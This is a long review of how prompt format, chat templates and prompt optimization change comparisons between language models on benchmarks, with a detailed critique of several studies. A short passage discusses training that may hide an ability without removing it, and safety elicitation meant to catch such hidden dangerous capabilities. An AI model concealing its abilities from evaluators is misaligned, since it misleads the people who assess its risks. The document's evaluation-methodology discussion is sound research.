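Shapira and colleagues conclude that the base models' advantage comes from the models' weights, not the prompt format. The evidence for the direction of the advantage is good, since base models won about five times as often as aligned models even in the aligned models' own template. However, the advantage is limited to decisions that follow earlier rounds. Aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining and 62 to 28 on a separate set of one-off choices between lotteries.

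The size of the advantage is less certain, since the win ratio nearly halves when both models get the same format. The gap is larger when each model gets its native format than when both get plain text, which suggests that the aligned models predicted people better in plain text than in their own chat template. This inference is tentative because win ratios only loosely track average scores. Shapira and colleagues set out to rule out the objection that the chat template hampers aligned models. If the inference is right, that objection is partly true, but it doesn't explain which models win.

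A win ratio is also a poor measure of effect size, because every win counts the same. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.39 with human decisions and the aligned version had −0.27. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.40. Each pair counts as one win for the base model. Base models won the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes games 81 to 13, but the median difference in correlation was only 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest. In bargaining, where base models won 75 to 4, the median difference ranged from 0.22 to 0.36. The ratio also rises faster as the share of wins approaches 100 percent. Going from 83 to 91 percent roughly doubles it, while going from 50 to 58 percent raises it only from 1.0 to 1.4.

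### How the filters affect the ratio

The 120 pairs and four families of games give 480 possible comparisons, and the native result uses 235 of them. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a family if either model put, on average, less than 80 percent of its probability on the permitted decisions, or if both models' correlations with human decisions were below 0.3. Their appendix shows the native result with and without each filter.

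| Filters applied | Base wins | Aligned wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Probability only | 284 | 50 | 5.7 |
| Correlation only | 241 | 27 | 8.9 |
| Both | 213 | 22 | 9.7 |

Base models win most comparisons whichever filters are applied, but the filters change the ratio of wins more than the format does. Both filters are sensible, because a model that puts most of its probability on other words isn't really making a prediction, and when neither model predicts well, the winner may be a matter of luck. But the correlation filter selects comparisons by the same quantity that decides them, so the 9.7 to 1 ratio describes only the pairs in which at least one model was fairly good at the task.

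The filters also make it hard to compare ratios across formats, because a model may pass in one format and fail in another. The published p-values suggest this happened. If 235 comparisons split 5.0 to 1, the binomial test that Shapira and colleagues used would give a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. They report one below 10⁻³⁴ for plain text, which would take roughly 300 comparisons or more. The plain-text result therefore seems to include many comparisons that the native result leaves out. If those comparisons were closer, the ratio could fall without any model predicting worse. Reporting the average difference in correlation for only the comparisons that pass in all four cells would show how much the format itself contributes.

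Similar caution applies to Shapira and colleagues' test of different wordings. They tried 14, of which ten left enough valid pairs, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across those ten. The other four included endings such as "The decision is:" instead of the structured text. With two of these endings, the base models' probability on permitted decisions dropped from about 90 percent to below 10. The base models' advantage holds across wordings they can handle, but an evaluator who counted unusable answers as failures might well have found the aligned models ahead on the rest.

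### Testing base models on text they can complete

Some writers want base models tested for their own sake. *run evals on base models too*, another LessWrong post, criticizes Google DeepMind for running its capability tests only on models already trained with human or AI feedback. Such training may stop a model from displaying an ability without removing it. The post gives the example of a hypothetical chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight but punish it for winning. Anyone who then tested the program by playing against it would underestimate its ability.

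A commenter added an argument about format. Most of the chess in a model's training data is in PGN, a notation that lists the moves of a game. A plain prompt in this notation might be:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

A base model continues the record of a chess game with White's next move. The commenter argued that if the model learned chess mainly from such records, it should play better when it continues one than when someone describes the position in a chat and asks for advice. The commenter expected the same of other abilities that come mostly from the initial training, but offered no measurements.

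One objection to using the plain format is that hardly anyone asks a chatbot for chess advice by sending an unfinished game record. This objection is decisive if the goal is to measure how good a chess tutor the product makes. It matters much less to a safety evaluator who wants to know what a model could do once someone has trained away its restraint, or to a researcher who wants to know what the later training changed.

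A stronger objection in the same discussion is that base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks, even with many worked examples. The commenter cited METR, an evaluation organization, which found that GPT-4's base model performed poorly in its setup. Developers also want their products to be good at software engineering, so later training usually strengthens that ability instead of hiding it. For dangerous abilities that a model might hide, the commenter recommended testing a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to do whatever it is asked. That seems right for tasks that take many steps. Chess has a natural completion format, so testing the base model takes little effort, but repairing a large program has no comparable document for a model to continue.

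Moving from a chat question to a game record changes both the content of the prompt and its markers. To find out which change made the difference, an evaluator would need to put the record inside a user's turn.

### Reporting agreement and disagreement

"The result was robust to prompt format" can mean that the same model won in both formats or that the gap was about the same size, and a reader needs to know which. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* distinguishes the two. Its main experiments used plain text, and it then repeated the comparison with Qwen's chat template. At every size, the tuned model again matched the reference ordering better than its base version, but two of the tuned models did so by much larger margins than before. The paper claims only that the tuned models stayed ahead, and it notes that the second run has no uncertainty estimates.

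A full report gives the score in each of the four cells, the gap in each format, and the interaction, all with confidence intervals. The interaction needs its own interval because comparing two significance tests can mislead. Suppose the gap is 6 points in plain text, with an interval from 2 to 10, and 3 points in chat, with an interval from −1 to 7. The gaps differ by 3 points, and if their errors are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 9. The data are therefore compatible with no interaction, and they don't show that the advantage disappears in chat, even though only the plain-text gap is significant. Since both formats use the same questions, the evaluator can usually get a better interval by calculating the interaction question by question.

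When one model clearly leads in plain text and the other clearly leads in chat, authors should report a winner for each format. If model A leads by 8 points in plain text and trails by 2 in chat, its average lead of 3 points matches neither result and depends on weighting the two formats equally. An author who reports a single headline gap should say which format it comes from and why, and should have chosen that format before seeing the scores.

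The report should also count unusable answers separately for each model and format. A base model that gets 30 percent right and writes gibberish for the rest fails differently from one that answers every question clearly and gets 30 percent right. If evaluators drop unusable answers, they should score both formats on the same questions. Otherwise, the gap may change only because the questions differ.

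## The case for finding each model's best format

An evaluator who runs two models in plain text and in chat has still tried only two formats, and another might suit one of the models much better. Supporters of model-specific formats argue that capability means what a model can do, so an evaluator should look for the prompt that produces its best results. In their view, testing with a shared prompt measures how well each model performs with one evaluator's wording. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and it can also include giving the model tools or further training.

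Tuning the prompt format changes the gap between two models only if it helps one more than the other, so the case for finding each model's best format depends on how much the gains differ.

### Buyers and safety evaluators

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to companies that build products on language models. These companies commonly rewrite the prompt to suit the model they use. A company that picks a model by its score on a standard prompt may pick the wrong one, because its product won't use that prompt.

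Stanford's HELM takes the opposite approach, using simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations". The two sides disagree about what the score describes. A buyer with engineers available to tune prompts wants to know how well the model performs with a tuned prompt, but HELM's choice better serves someone who types a question once and expects an answer.

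Safety evaluators have another reason to search for a model's best format. If a model could help someone break into a computer network, but the evaluator's prompt doesn't reveal this, the developer may release the model without safeguards. An attacker may try other prompts. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes a similar rule in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use.

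In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) says a test score should reflect what someone could plausibly get out of the model with more work after training. Under METR's example protocol, evaluators improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a task) on one set of tasks, then score the model on another. They also read the records of failed runs to check whether the task, the scoring or the software caused the failure. To decide whether the elicitation was good enough, they ask whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score.

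The same concern applies to comparisons between training conditions. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and its score with one prompt falls from 60 to 20. If a few days of work on prompts raises the original model's score to 62 and the retrained one's to 55, then most of the apparent 40-point drop came from using the wrong prompt.

Safety evaluators can defend reporting a model's highest score across formats partly because missing a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating one. That reason doesn't apply to a company that wants to advertise a lead over a competitor.

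### What a prompt optimizer searches

People can tune prompts by hand, but the results depend on their skill and patience. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) automated the work by connecting HELM to DSPy, a programming framework with optimizers that build and select prompts. For GSM8K, for example, they gave the optimizers 6,725 questions as a source of worked examples and 100 validation questions for comparing candidate prompts. They kept 1,000 test questions separate.

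One of the optimizers, Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search (BFRS), works as follows.

1. The model answers questions from the first pool. When an answer scores well enough, the optimizer saves the question and the model's output as a candidate worked example.
2. The optimizer picks a random set of up to three candidates and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model answers the validation questions with this prompt, and the optimizer records the score.
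4. After 16 trials, the optimizer returns the prompt with the highest validation score. HELM then runs that prompt on the test questions.

A second optimizer, MIPROv2, also changes the instruction. A language model proposes new instructions based on a summary of the dataset, the candidate examples and the results of earlier trials. The optimizer uses the scores so far to estimate which combinations of instruction and examples will do well, and mostly tests those. Aali and colleagues ran it for 13 trials.

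These optimizers search over instructions and worked examples, which are only part of a prompt format. They wouldn't test whether a model does better without its chat template unless someone added that option to the search.

### How much tuning changes the gap

Aali and colleagues compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives. They tested six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B) on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical benchmarks (MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets). Taking each model's best result raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average and changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks.

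The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The average gap between the two leading models, o3 Mini and Claude, shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4. On GPQA, however, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 points to 4.3. The table below gives the two models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where their ranking reversed.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini | Gap (Claude minus o3 Mini) |
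|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 76.3 | 77.1 | −0.8 |
| Same instruction in DSPy's layout | 77.7 | 78.4 | −0.7 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 79.7 | 76.2 | 3.5 |
| BFRS | 80.1 | 76.5 | 3.6 |
| MIPROv2 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 4.5 |
| Highest of the five for each model | 80.6 | 78.4 | 2.2 |

Claude takes the lead as soon as the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, before any search begins. o3 Mini is already a reasoning model, so it has less to gain from that request. The 95 percent intervals extend about 3 points either side of each score, so in most rows it is unclear which model is ahead.

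The averages over all models and benchmarks follow the same pattern. Accuracy was 60.5 percent with the standard prompt, 61.4 in DSPy's layout, 66.2 with the request for reasoning and 66.3 with the optimizers. Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which an evaluator could do with every model. These results are good evidence that HELM's standard prompt distorts some gaps between models, but weaker evidence that each model needs its own prompt search.

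Sadjoli and colleagues searched for each model's best prompt separately and reported larger changes in rank. They tested five anonymized models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal company ones. GPT-4o suggested improvements to each model's instruction. They compared the rankings before and after tuning using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. When they also tuned the worked examples, which they did only on the public datasets, it averaged 0.36.

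The rankings changed partly because several models had almost equal scores at the start. On GSM8K, the initial scores ranged from 80.7 to 85.0 percent. With only 300 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the original order was largely due to chance. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimization only once. Their Text-to-SQL test included the examples used for tuning, and the detailed results table repeats GSM8K scores in the MMLU rows, so readers can't check the MMLU result.

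Some of the changes are too large for near-ties to explain, though. On GSM8K, Model A led Model D by 2 points with the original instruction but trailed it by 11 after tuning. Model D's score rose from 81.3 to 93.0, while Model A's fell from 83.3 to 82.0.

An example from the appendix suggests one reason. The scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer. Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but its final sentence ended with "after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. The tuned instruction was to highlight the final answer at the end, and with it the program recorded 91. In this case, the search corrected a score that understated the model's ability to do the arithmetic. A better scoring program would have fixed the problem for every model without any tuning.

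### A declared maximum and a hidden one

Suppose a developer tries forty prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, then publishes its model's best score beside the competitor's single score. Both scores may be accurate, but the gap between them partly reflects the extra prompts. Readers who don't know about the other thirty-nine prompts will credit the model with the whole gap. A developer who runs the same search on both models and reports it is instead comparing how they perform after a given amount of tuning.

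A best-of-many score is a fair estimate of tuned performance if the evaluator discloses the search, gives every model the same budget, and chooses the format using data separate from the test set. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the framework, suggests asking how models compare on GSM8K "with program P when compiled with strategy S", rather than simply how they compare on GSM8K. The strategy includes the optimizer and its settings, so someone else can repeat the search. Aali and colleagues warn that without safeguards, tuning could encourage people to game leaderboards, and they suggest, among other things, reporting search budgets.

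*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) shows how much separate data matters in a diagnostic experiment. An optimizer reached 95.3 percent accuracy when it received test examples as feedback, but only 73.4 percent when the experimenters withheld them. The 22-point difference is almost no evidence of better accuracy on new questions. An evaluator who never shows an optimizer the test questions can still make a milder version of the same mistake by running several finished prompts on the test and reporting the highest score, which may be partly due to luck. *Gaperon* is open to this objection because it chooses between scores with and without a chat template, although it declares that choice.

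Aali and colleagues also chose among formats after seeing the test results. Their optimizers never saw the test questions, but they calculated the headline gain from the highest of five test scores for each model. This made little difference, because using any one of the request for reasoning, BFRS or MIPROv2 for every model would have given an average gain of between 5.6 and 6.0 points instead of 6.1.

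The warning about selection data is older than these optimizers. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined the claim that models such as GPT-3 could learn a task from a handful of examples. Researchers had often used many more labeled examples to choose the prompt, without counting them. Perez and colleagues asked how well someone could choose a prompt with only five examples.

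The researchers tested nine models on LAMA, a set of facts to complete, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It had 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. In one method, the model predicted the answer to each of five examples, with the other four as worked examples, and the researchers picked the prompt that made the right answers most likely. Prompts chosen this way did 5 to 7 points worse than the prompt that did best on a large held-out set. They closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

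This also affected comparisons between models. With a prompt chosen on the large held-out set, a smaller model often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen using five examples. Perez and colleagues mainly objected that nobody counted the data used to choose prompts, which is a separate problem from reusing the test questions. An evaluator can keep validation and test questions apart and still mislead readers by using 500 validation questions for one model and 5 for the other. The search budget should therefore include the number of labeled examples as well as the number of prompts.

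### What a finite search cannot establish

A search tries only some of the possible prompts, so it may miss a better one. Leaving aside sampling error, the best score on fresh questions is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. But lower bounds for two models aren't enough to determine the gap between what the models can do. If the search finds 70 percent for model A and 65 for model B, either model might still reach 80 with a prompt that nobody tried.

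When a model is tested for a dangerous ability, METR suggests raising the measured score to allow for what further elicitation might add, then comparing the result with a safety threshold. This doesn't work for measuring a gap between two models, because further elicitation could improve either one. The evaluator can say which model did better after a stated search for each model's best format, but claiming that it is more capable requires an argument that the search came about equally close to both models' limits.

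Giving both models the same number of trials doesn't guarantee this. MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 56.5 percent, from 64.7 with the standard prompt and 68.5 with the request for reasoning. The same optimizer gave Claude its best score. The optimizer is meant for 200 or more questions, but MMLU-Pro supplied only 35 for building prompts and 35 for validation. In Sadjoli and colleagues' study, the optimizer wrote Model E a prompt that didn't clearly mark the worked examples as examples. Model E usually answered both the examples and the real question, and the scoring program read the first answer it found. Sadjoli and colleagues think the critic model acted as if Model E would understand.

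Keeping a new prompt only when it improves the validation score helps, but doesn't guarantee a better test score. Sadjoli and colleagues applied this rule when tuning instructions, but Model C's test score on a dataset of questions for a business consultant still fell from 68.2 to 64.9, taking it from first place to last.

The budget also includes the maximum length of a reply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, preregistered a study of three prompt optimizers and capped replies at 200 tokens. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the tuned prompts raised the score by 21 to 34 points, but far more replies broke a rule about citing sources, which the score did not measure. Han and Kim found afterward that the new prompts made the model reason first, so 13.9 to 47.0 percent of replies reached the cap before giving an answer. With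 a cap of 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared and accuracy rose further. When two models are compared under the same cap, the one that reasons at greater length may be cut off before it answers, even if the other is not.

Fine-tuning may not remove the need to search for a good prompt format, so an evaluator who trains a model in one reasonable format can't assume the result is close to the model's limit. In chess experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the experimenters presented the game so far either as a single record in one user message or as alternating user and assistant turns, each containing a move. They fine-tuned the model separately on each version. Training mostly removed the differences between several wordings of the single-record prompt, but the models trained on the turn-by-turn version still made illegal moves more often. Someone who had fine-tuned only in that format would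 have underestimated what the same model could do with the same information.

The experiments covered one model and one game, and the formats differed more clearly in the rate of illegal moves than in the quality of the legal ones. Commenters noted that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may adjust a model only lightly, and that more training data might have removed the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning is a poor way to bring out an ability. It does mean that a safety evaluator who fine-tunes a model in one format and sees it fail should repeat the training in other formats before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

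## The case for reporting scores over many formats

An evaluator who searches for the best format gets scores under many formats but usually reports only one. Some researchers argue for reporting them all. They reason that if several formats are equally defensible, the score from any one of them is a single draw from a distribution, and another evaluator making equally reasonable choices would have got a different score. The gap between two models' scores also varies with the format, and readers who don't know by how much can't tell how far to trust the reported gap.

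### From one score to a distribution

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using changes that few people would expect to matter. They wrote a grammar that varies a prompt's separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering but not its wording. A variant might use "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage", or Roman numerals instead of letters. They then measured the spread, the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy over equivalent formats.

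FormatSpread is a search program that avoids running every format on every question, which would take a lot of compute. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from these estimates, then tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. Promising formats therefore get most of the runs. After using half its budget to search for the best format, it searches for the worst one in the same way.

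Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. The largest spread, 76 points, was on LLaMA-2-13B, a base model from 2023, and is now mostly of historical interest. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under a different format about 14 percent of the time. In 76 percent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so an evaluator could have reported either model as significantly better by choosing the format.

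Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording instead. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, threw out the rewrites that no longer described the task, and kept around 200 versions of each instruction. They then ranked up to 16 open models under every version. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. They tested each version on no more than 100 questions, so some of the disagreement is noise, but noise can't explain the most extreme cases. Changing a comma to a colon in a question about rhymes raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 0.08 to 0.85.

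Mizrahi and colleagues don't think one summary of the distribution suits everyone. A developer who will put the model behind a fixed prompt should look at the maximum, checked on fresh questions. A company announcing a new model should report the average. For a service that many people will use in many ways, they propose a combined score:

combined = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

On one rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74 but averaged only 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The model therefore does poorly on that task for nearly everyone except users who can find and keep the right wording.

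### Estimating a hundred scores for the price of two

Testing a model with 200 prompt templates takes 200 times as many runs as testing it with one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that runs only a small share of the possible pairs of template and question. Suppose there are 100 templates and 1,000 questions, which makes 100,000 pairs, and the evaluator can make only 2,000 runs. PromptEval spreads the runs evenly, so that each template gets 20 questions and each question appears with two templates.

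A plain average over 20 questions would typically be off by about 10 points, partly because some templates happen to get harder questions than others. PromptEval corrects for this with a model that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − βⱼ)])

The method fits these numbers to the 2,000 observed results and uses them to predict the other 98,000. Its more accurate versions also use features of each template's text, so results for one template help estimate the scores of similar ones. Each template's estimated score combines its observed and predicted results, and the 100 estimates form the distribution.

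On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. They suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as what someone with no experience of writing prompts might get. Estimating the median takes fewer runs than estimating the extremes.

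The distribution of each model's scores still doesn't determine the distribution of the gap between the models. In the invented example below, Model B has the same four scores in both cases, but in a different order.

| Format | Model A | Model B, case 1 | Gap, case 1 | Model B, case 2 | Gap, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 | 2 | 70 | −10 |
| 2 | 64 | 62 | 2 | 66 | −2 |
| 3 | 68 | 66 | 2 | 62 | 6 |
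| 4 | 72 | 70 | 2 | 58 | 14 |

Two models' averages and ranges can be the same whether Model A leads by 2 points in every format or the winner depends on the format. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to subtract one model's score from the other's in each format, then summarize the differences. With PromptEval, this means using the same templates for both models and accounting for the estimation errors of both scores in each difference.

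Large spreads on single tasks don't always change the ranking on a large benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates that varied the layout much as FormatSpread does. Within a single subject, most models' scores varied by around 10 points on average. Across all 57 subjects combined, the variation was relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model under every template. Rankings were less stable in a separate experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini judged the replies of four models of similar ability and the templates varied the judge's instructions. The order of the four models changed under 36 percent of those templates.

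Newer models are still sensitive to prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested open and commercial models and found that changes to the input that preserve its meaning can lower performance by up to about 21 percent. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues) examined 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. This is partly because a score near 100 percent has little room to vary. Other researchers are trying to reduce the variation in scores rather than report it. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for making models less sensitive to formatting, using eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and 52 tasks.

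### Parupudi's 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, preprint, August 2026) investigates which questions are responsible when a change of format reorders a leaderboard. It covers 12 open chat-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA under 26 configurations.

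The model generates an answer in 24 of the configurations, which combine four layouts with six orders of the options. Three of the layouts label the options with letters and one uses digits. The remaining two configurations use the cloze layout and score each option by its likelihood, adjusted for the option's length. Parupudi uses one configuration, with lettered options in their original order, as the reference that defines the leaderboard.

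A question is robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise.

The top model on the reference leaderboard, gemma4-31b, got between 31 and 89 percent of the questions right, depending on the configuration. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, as the table shows.

| Layout | Configurations | First place | Lead over second place, in questions |
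|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods | 6 | gemma4-31b in all | 158 to 206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | gemma4-31b in all | 187 to 240 |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all | 91 to 292 |
| Letters, with a longer instruction | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 7 to 27 |
| Cloze, scored by likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 1 and 3 |

Parupudi then compared each model with the one just below it on the reference leaderboard. Ten of the 11 neighboring pairs had different scores, and on average 95.7 percent of the gap came from questions that were fragile for at least one of the two models. On the questions that were robust for both, five pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and the other two had differences that canceled out. Parupudi concludes that the questions both neighbors answer stably don't support the leaderboard's ordering of the two.

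The study did not vary the chat template, and the preprint never mentions one. All 12 models are chat-tuned, so how to interpret their scores depends heavily on whether they received their native format. The larger Qwen3 models scored around 80 percent under the reference configuration, even though replies were limited to eight tokens. They probably couldn't have done that if their template had made them reason first, so either they received plain text or someone had switched the reasoning off. Either way, the 26 configurations can't show how the gaps change between a plain and a chat format.

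### How much depends on two configurations

Two of the four winners come first only under likelihood scoring, where the top two models are one question apart in one configuration and three apart in the other. Without those configurations, two winners remain. Parupudi acknowledges that the order of llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b there is meaningless, and bases the claim on the switch between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b. That switch happens under all six orders of the options when digits replace plain letters, and the leads are too large to be due to chance. But the digit layout lowers scores generally. Even its winner never gets above 63 percent, compared with about 88 percent for the winner with plain letters, and part of that drop could come from replies that the scoring program couldn't parse.

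The lowest score in gemma4-31b's range probably comes from likelihood scoring too. With the options in their original order, the model got the same 41 percent of the questions right in all four generation layouts, so it scored at least 41 percent in each. Under likelihood scoring it fell to ninth and tenth place.

Parupudi names the scoring method as the most influential of the three choices. When only the order of the options changed, models answered an average of 60 percent of all questions correctly in every order. The figure was 40 percent when only the generation layout changed and 31 percent when the evaluator switched between generated answers and likelihoods. But that last switch also removes the options from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of likelihood scoring from the effect of hiding the options. A question that asks "which of the following" makes little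 sense without the options, and a model that fails it might still have picked the right letter from a list. An evaluator could have listed the options and compared the likelihoods of the four letters, as the EleutherAI harness can do.

Someone who thinks likelihood scoring is wrong for chat models can drop the two configurations that use it, as Parupudi says, and will see a smaller effect. The preprint comes with a record of every answer, so anyone can redo the calculation.

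### Why ties on robust questions are nearly built in

Parupudi's 95.7 percent figure is almost exactly what we would expect if gaps fell evenly across all questions, so it doesn't show that they are concentrated on fragile ones. Pairs of neighboring models shared between 72 and 336 robust questions out of 3,679, with an average of about 154, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent were fragile for at least one of the two models, and would account for about 96 percent of an evenly spread gap.

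Pooling all the gaps, instead of averaging over pairs, raises the figure to 99.7 percent, which is more than an even distribution would produce. But the definition makes stable disagreements very rare, because it requires one model to be right all 26 times and the other to be wrong all 26 times, including under the cloze layout.

A model that guesses is unlikely to get a question wrong under every order of the options. If it picks at random among four options, it has an 18 percent chance of being wrong six times in a row and about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong 24 times in a row. Real models don't guess at random, but always choosing the same position can have a similar effect. The six orders put every option first at least once, so a model that knew nothing and always answered A would be right under some order and wrong under another on every question, and every question would count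 as fragile.

Suppose one model knows the answer to a question and another is guessing. A benchmark needs questions like this to detect the difference in knowledge. Yet the guesser will almost certainly be right at least once, so the question counts as fragile. Parupudi considers the objection that fragile questions are just hard ones, and replies that questions a model always gets wrong count as robust. This reply doesn't cover questions that a model sometimes gets right by luck.

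The preprint's own results show that a gap can rest on fragile questions and still be dependable. The table gives five of the pairs.

| Pair (higher-ranked model first) | Gap, in points | Share of gap from fragile questions | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixtral-8x7b, llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 100% | 0 of 26 |
| gemma4-e4b, llama3.1-8b | 5.8 | 100% | 8 of 26 |
| qwen3-32b, qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 100% | 1 of 26 |
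| gemma4-31b, llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 99.4% | 8 of 26 |
| gemma4-12b, qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 66.7% | 21 of 26 |

The fragile share is 100 percent for the pair whose order never changes, and lowest for the pair whose order changes most often. Parupudi recommends comparing models on the questions that are robust for both, but mixtral-8x7b and llama3.2-3b would be equal under that comparison, even though mixtral-8x7b scored higher all 26 times. The number of reversals is much more informative. The size of a gap under one configuration is also a poor guide to its stability, since a gap of 5.8 points reversed in eight configurations and a gap of 5.2 points in only one.

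These checks still leave an important effect, since a typical configuration reversed the order of about 29 percent of model pairs across the whole leaderboard, relative to the reference. By contrast, one model led under all 100 MMLU templates, possibly because replacing a colon or a line break is a smaller change than relabeling the options or hiding them.

### When the default prompt is the outlier

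When a generated answer is marked wrong, researchers can't be certain whether the model or the scoring program failed. Testing embedding models avoids this problem because they don't write answers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and other software compares the lists to find or group texts with similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task, and the standard benchmark, MTEB, uses a single instruction for each model and task.

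Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six small embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 instructions for each dataset. Language models wrote the instructions and the researchers checked them by hand. Human-written instructions gave broadly similar results. The researchers then compared each model's published score with its scores across the instructions. The default prompt had deflated the BGE models' published scores on a tweet-classification task, which were near the bottom of the range, and inflated Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's score on a search task, which was in the upper part of its range. Most of the models' published scores tended to be above the median.

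When a default happens to lower one model's score and raise another's, both effects distort the gap between them. If bge-large used its best instructions and the other models kept their defaults, it would rise from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that someone who controlled every instruction could put any of the six models in first place, including bge-small, which normally came last, by giving that model its best instructions and the others their worst. They present this as an upper limit, not as a description of what contributors to the leaderboard do.

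Unlike the range for gemma4-31b, these results can't come from misread replies or a change of scoring method, and the variation is usually smaller. For a typical dataset, the standard deviation across instructions was 2 to 6 percent of a model's average score, though for the BGE models it reached 30 to 45 percent in a few cases. A distribution is useful even to someone who only wants one number, because without the other 39 scores, nobody could have known that a default instruction gave a model an unusually high or low score.

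### Who chooses the formats?

An evaluator who reports scores over many formats still has to choose which formats to include. Sclar and colleagues sampled formats from a grammar, Mizrahi and colleagues used rewrites by a language model, and Parupudi selected configurations that practitioners would defend. Maia Polo and colleagues list the choice of prompts as an open question. An evaluator who wanted a particular result could add more formats of the kind that favors it.

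The summary also depends on how the configurations are weighted, and simply counting them gives each one equal weight. In Parupudi's results, gemma4-31b comes first in 16 of 26 configurations, or 62 percent. For the same runs, its share drops to 44 percent if each of the six prompt templates counts equally, because the two cloze templates then count as much as the letter and digit ones. If generated answers and likelihoods each get half the weight, its share is 33 percent.

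When Mizrahi and colleagues put the faulty rewrites back in, their rankings by maximum, average and combined score hardly changed. This suggests that a few bad prompts in a large set do little harm, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to include a whole class of formats, such as the cloze layout.

A more basic objection is that an average over formats nobody uses doesn't measure anything users need to know. A hospital that has settled on one prompt for its assistant needs to know which model does better with that prompt. If Model A leads by 4 points with it, the hospital has no reason to care that Model B would win with digits as labels, and averaging the two results would give it a worse answer. People who defend testing with the format used in deployment are right about such cases.

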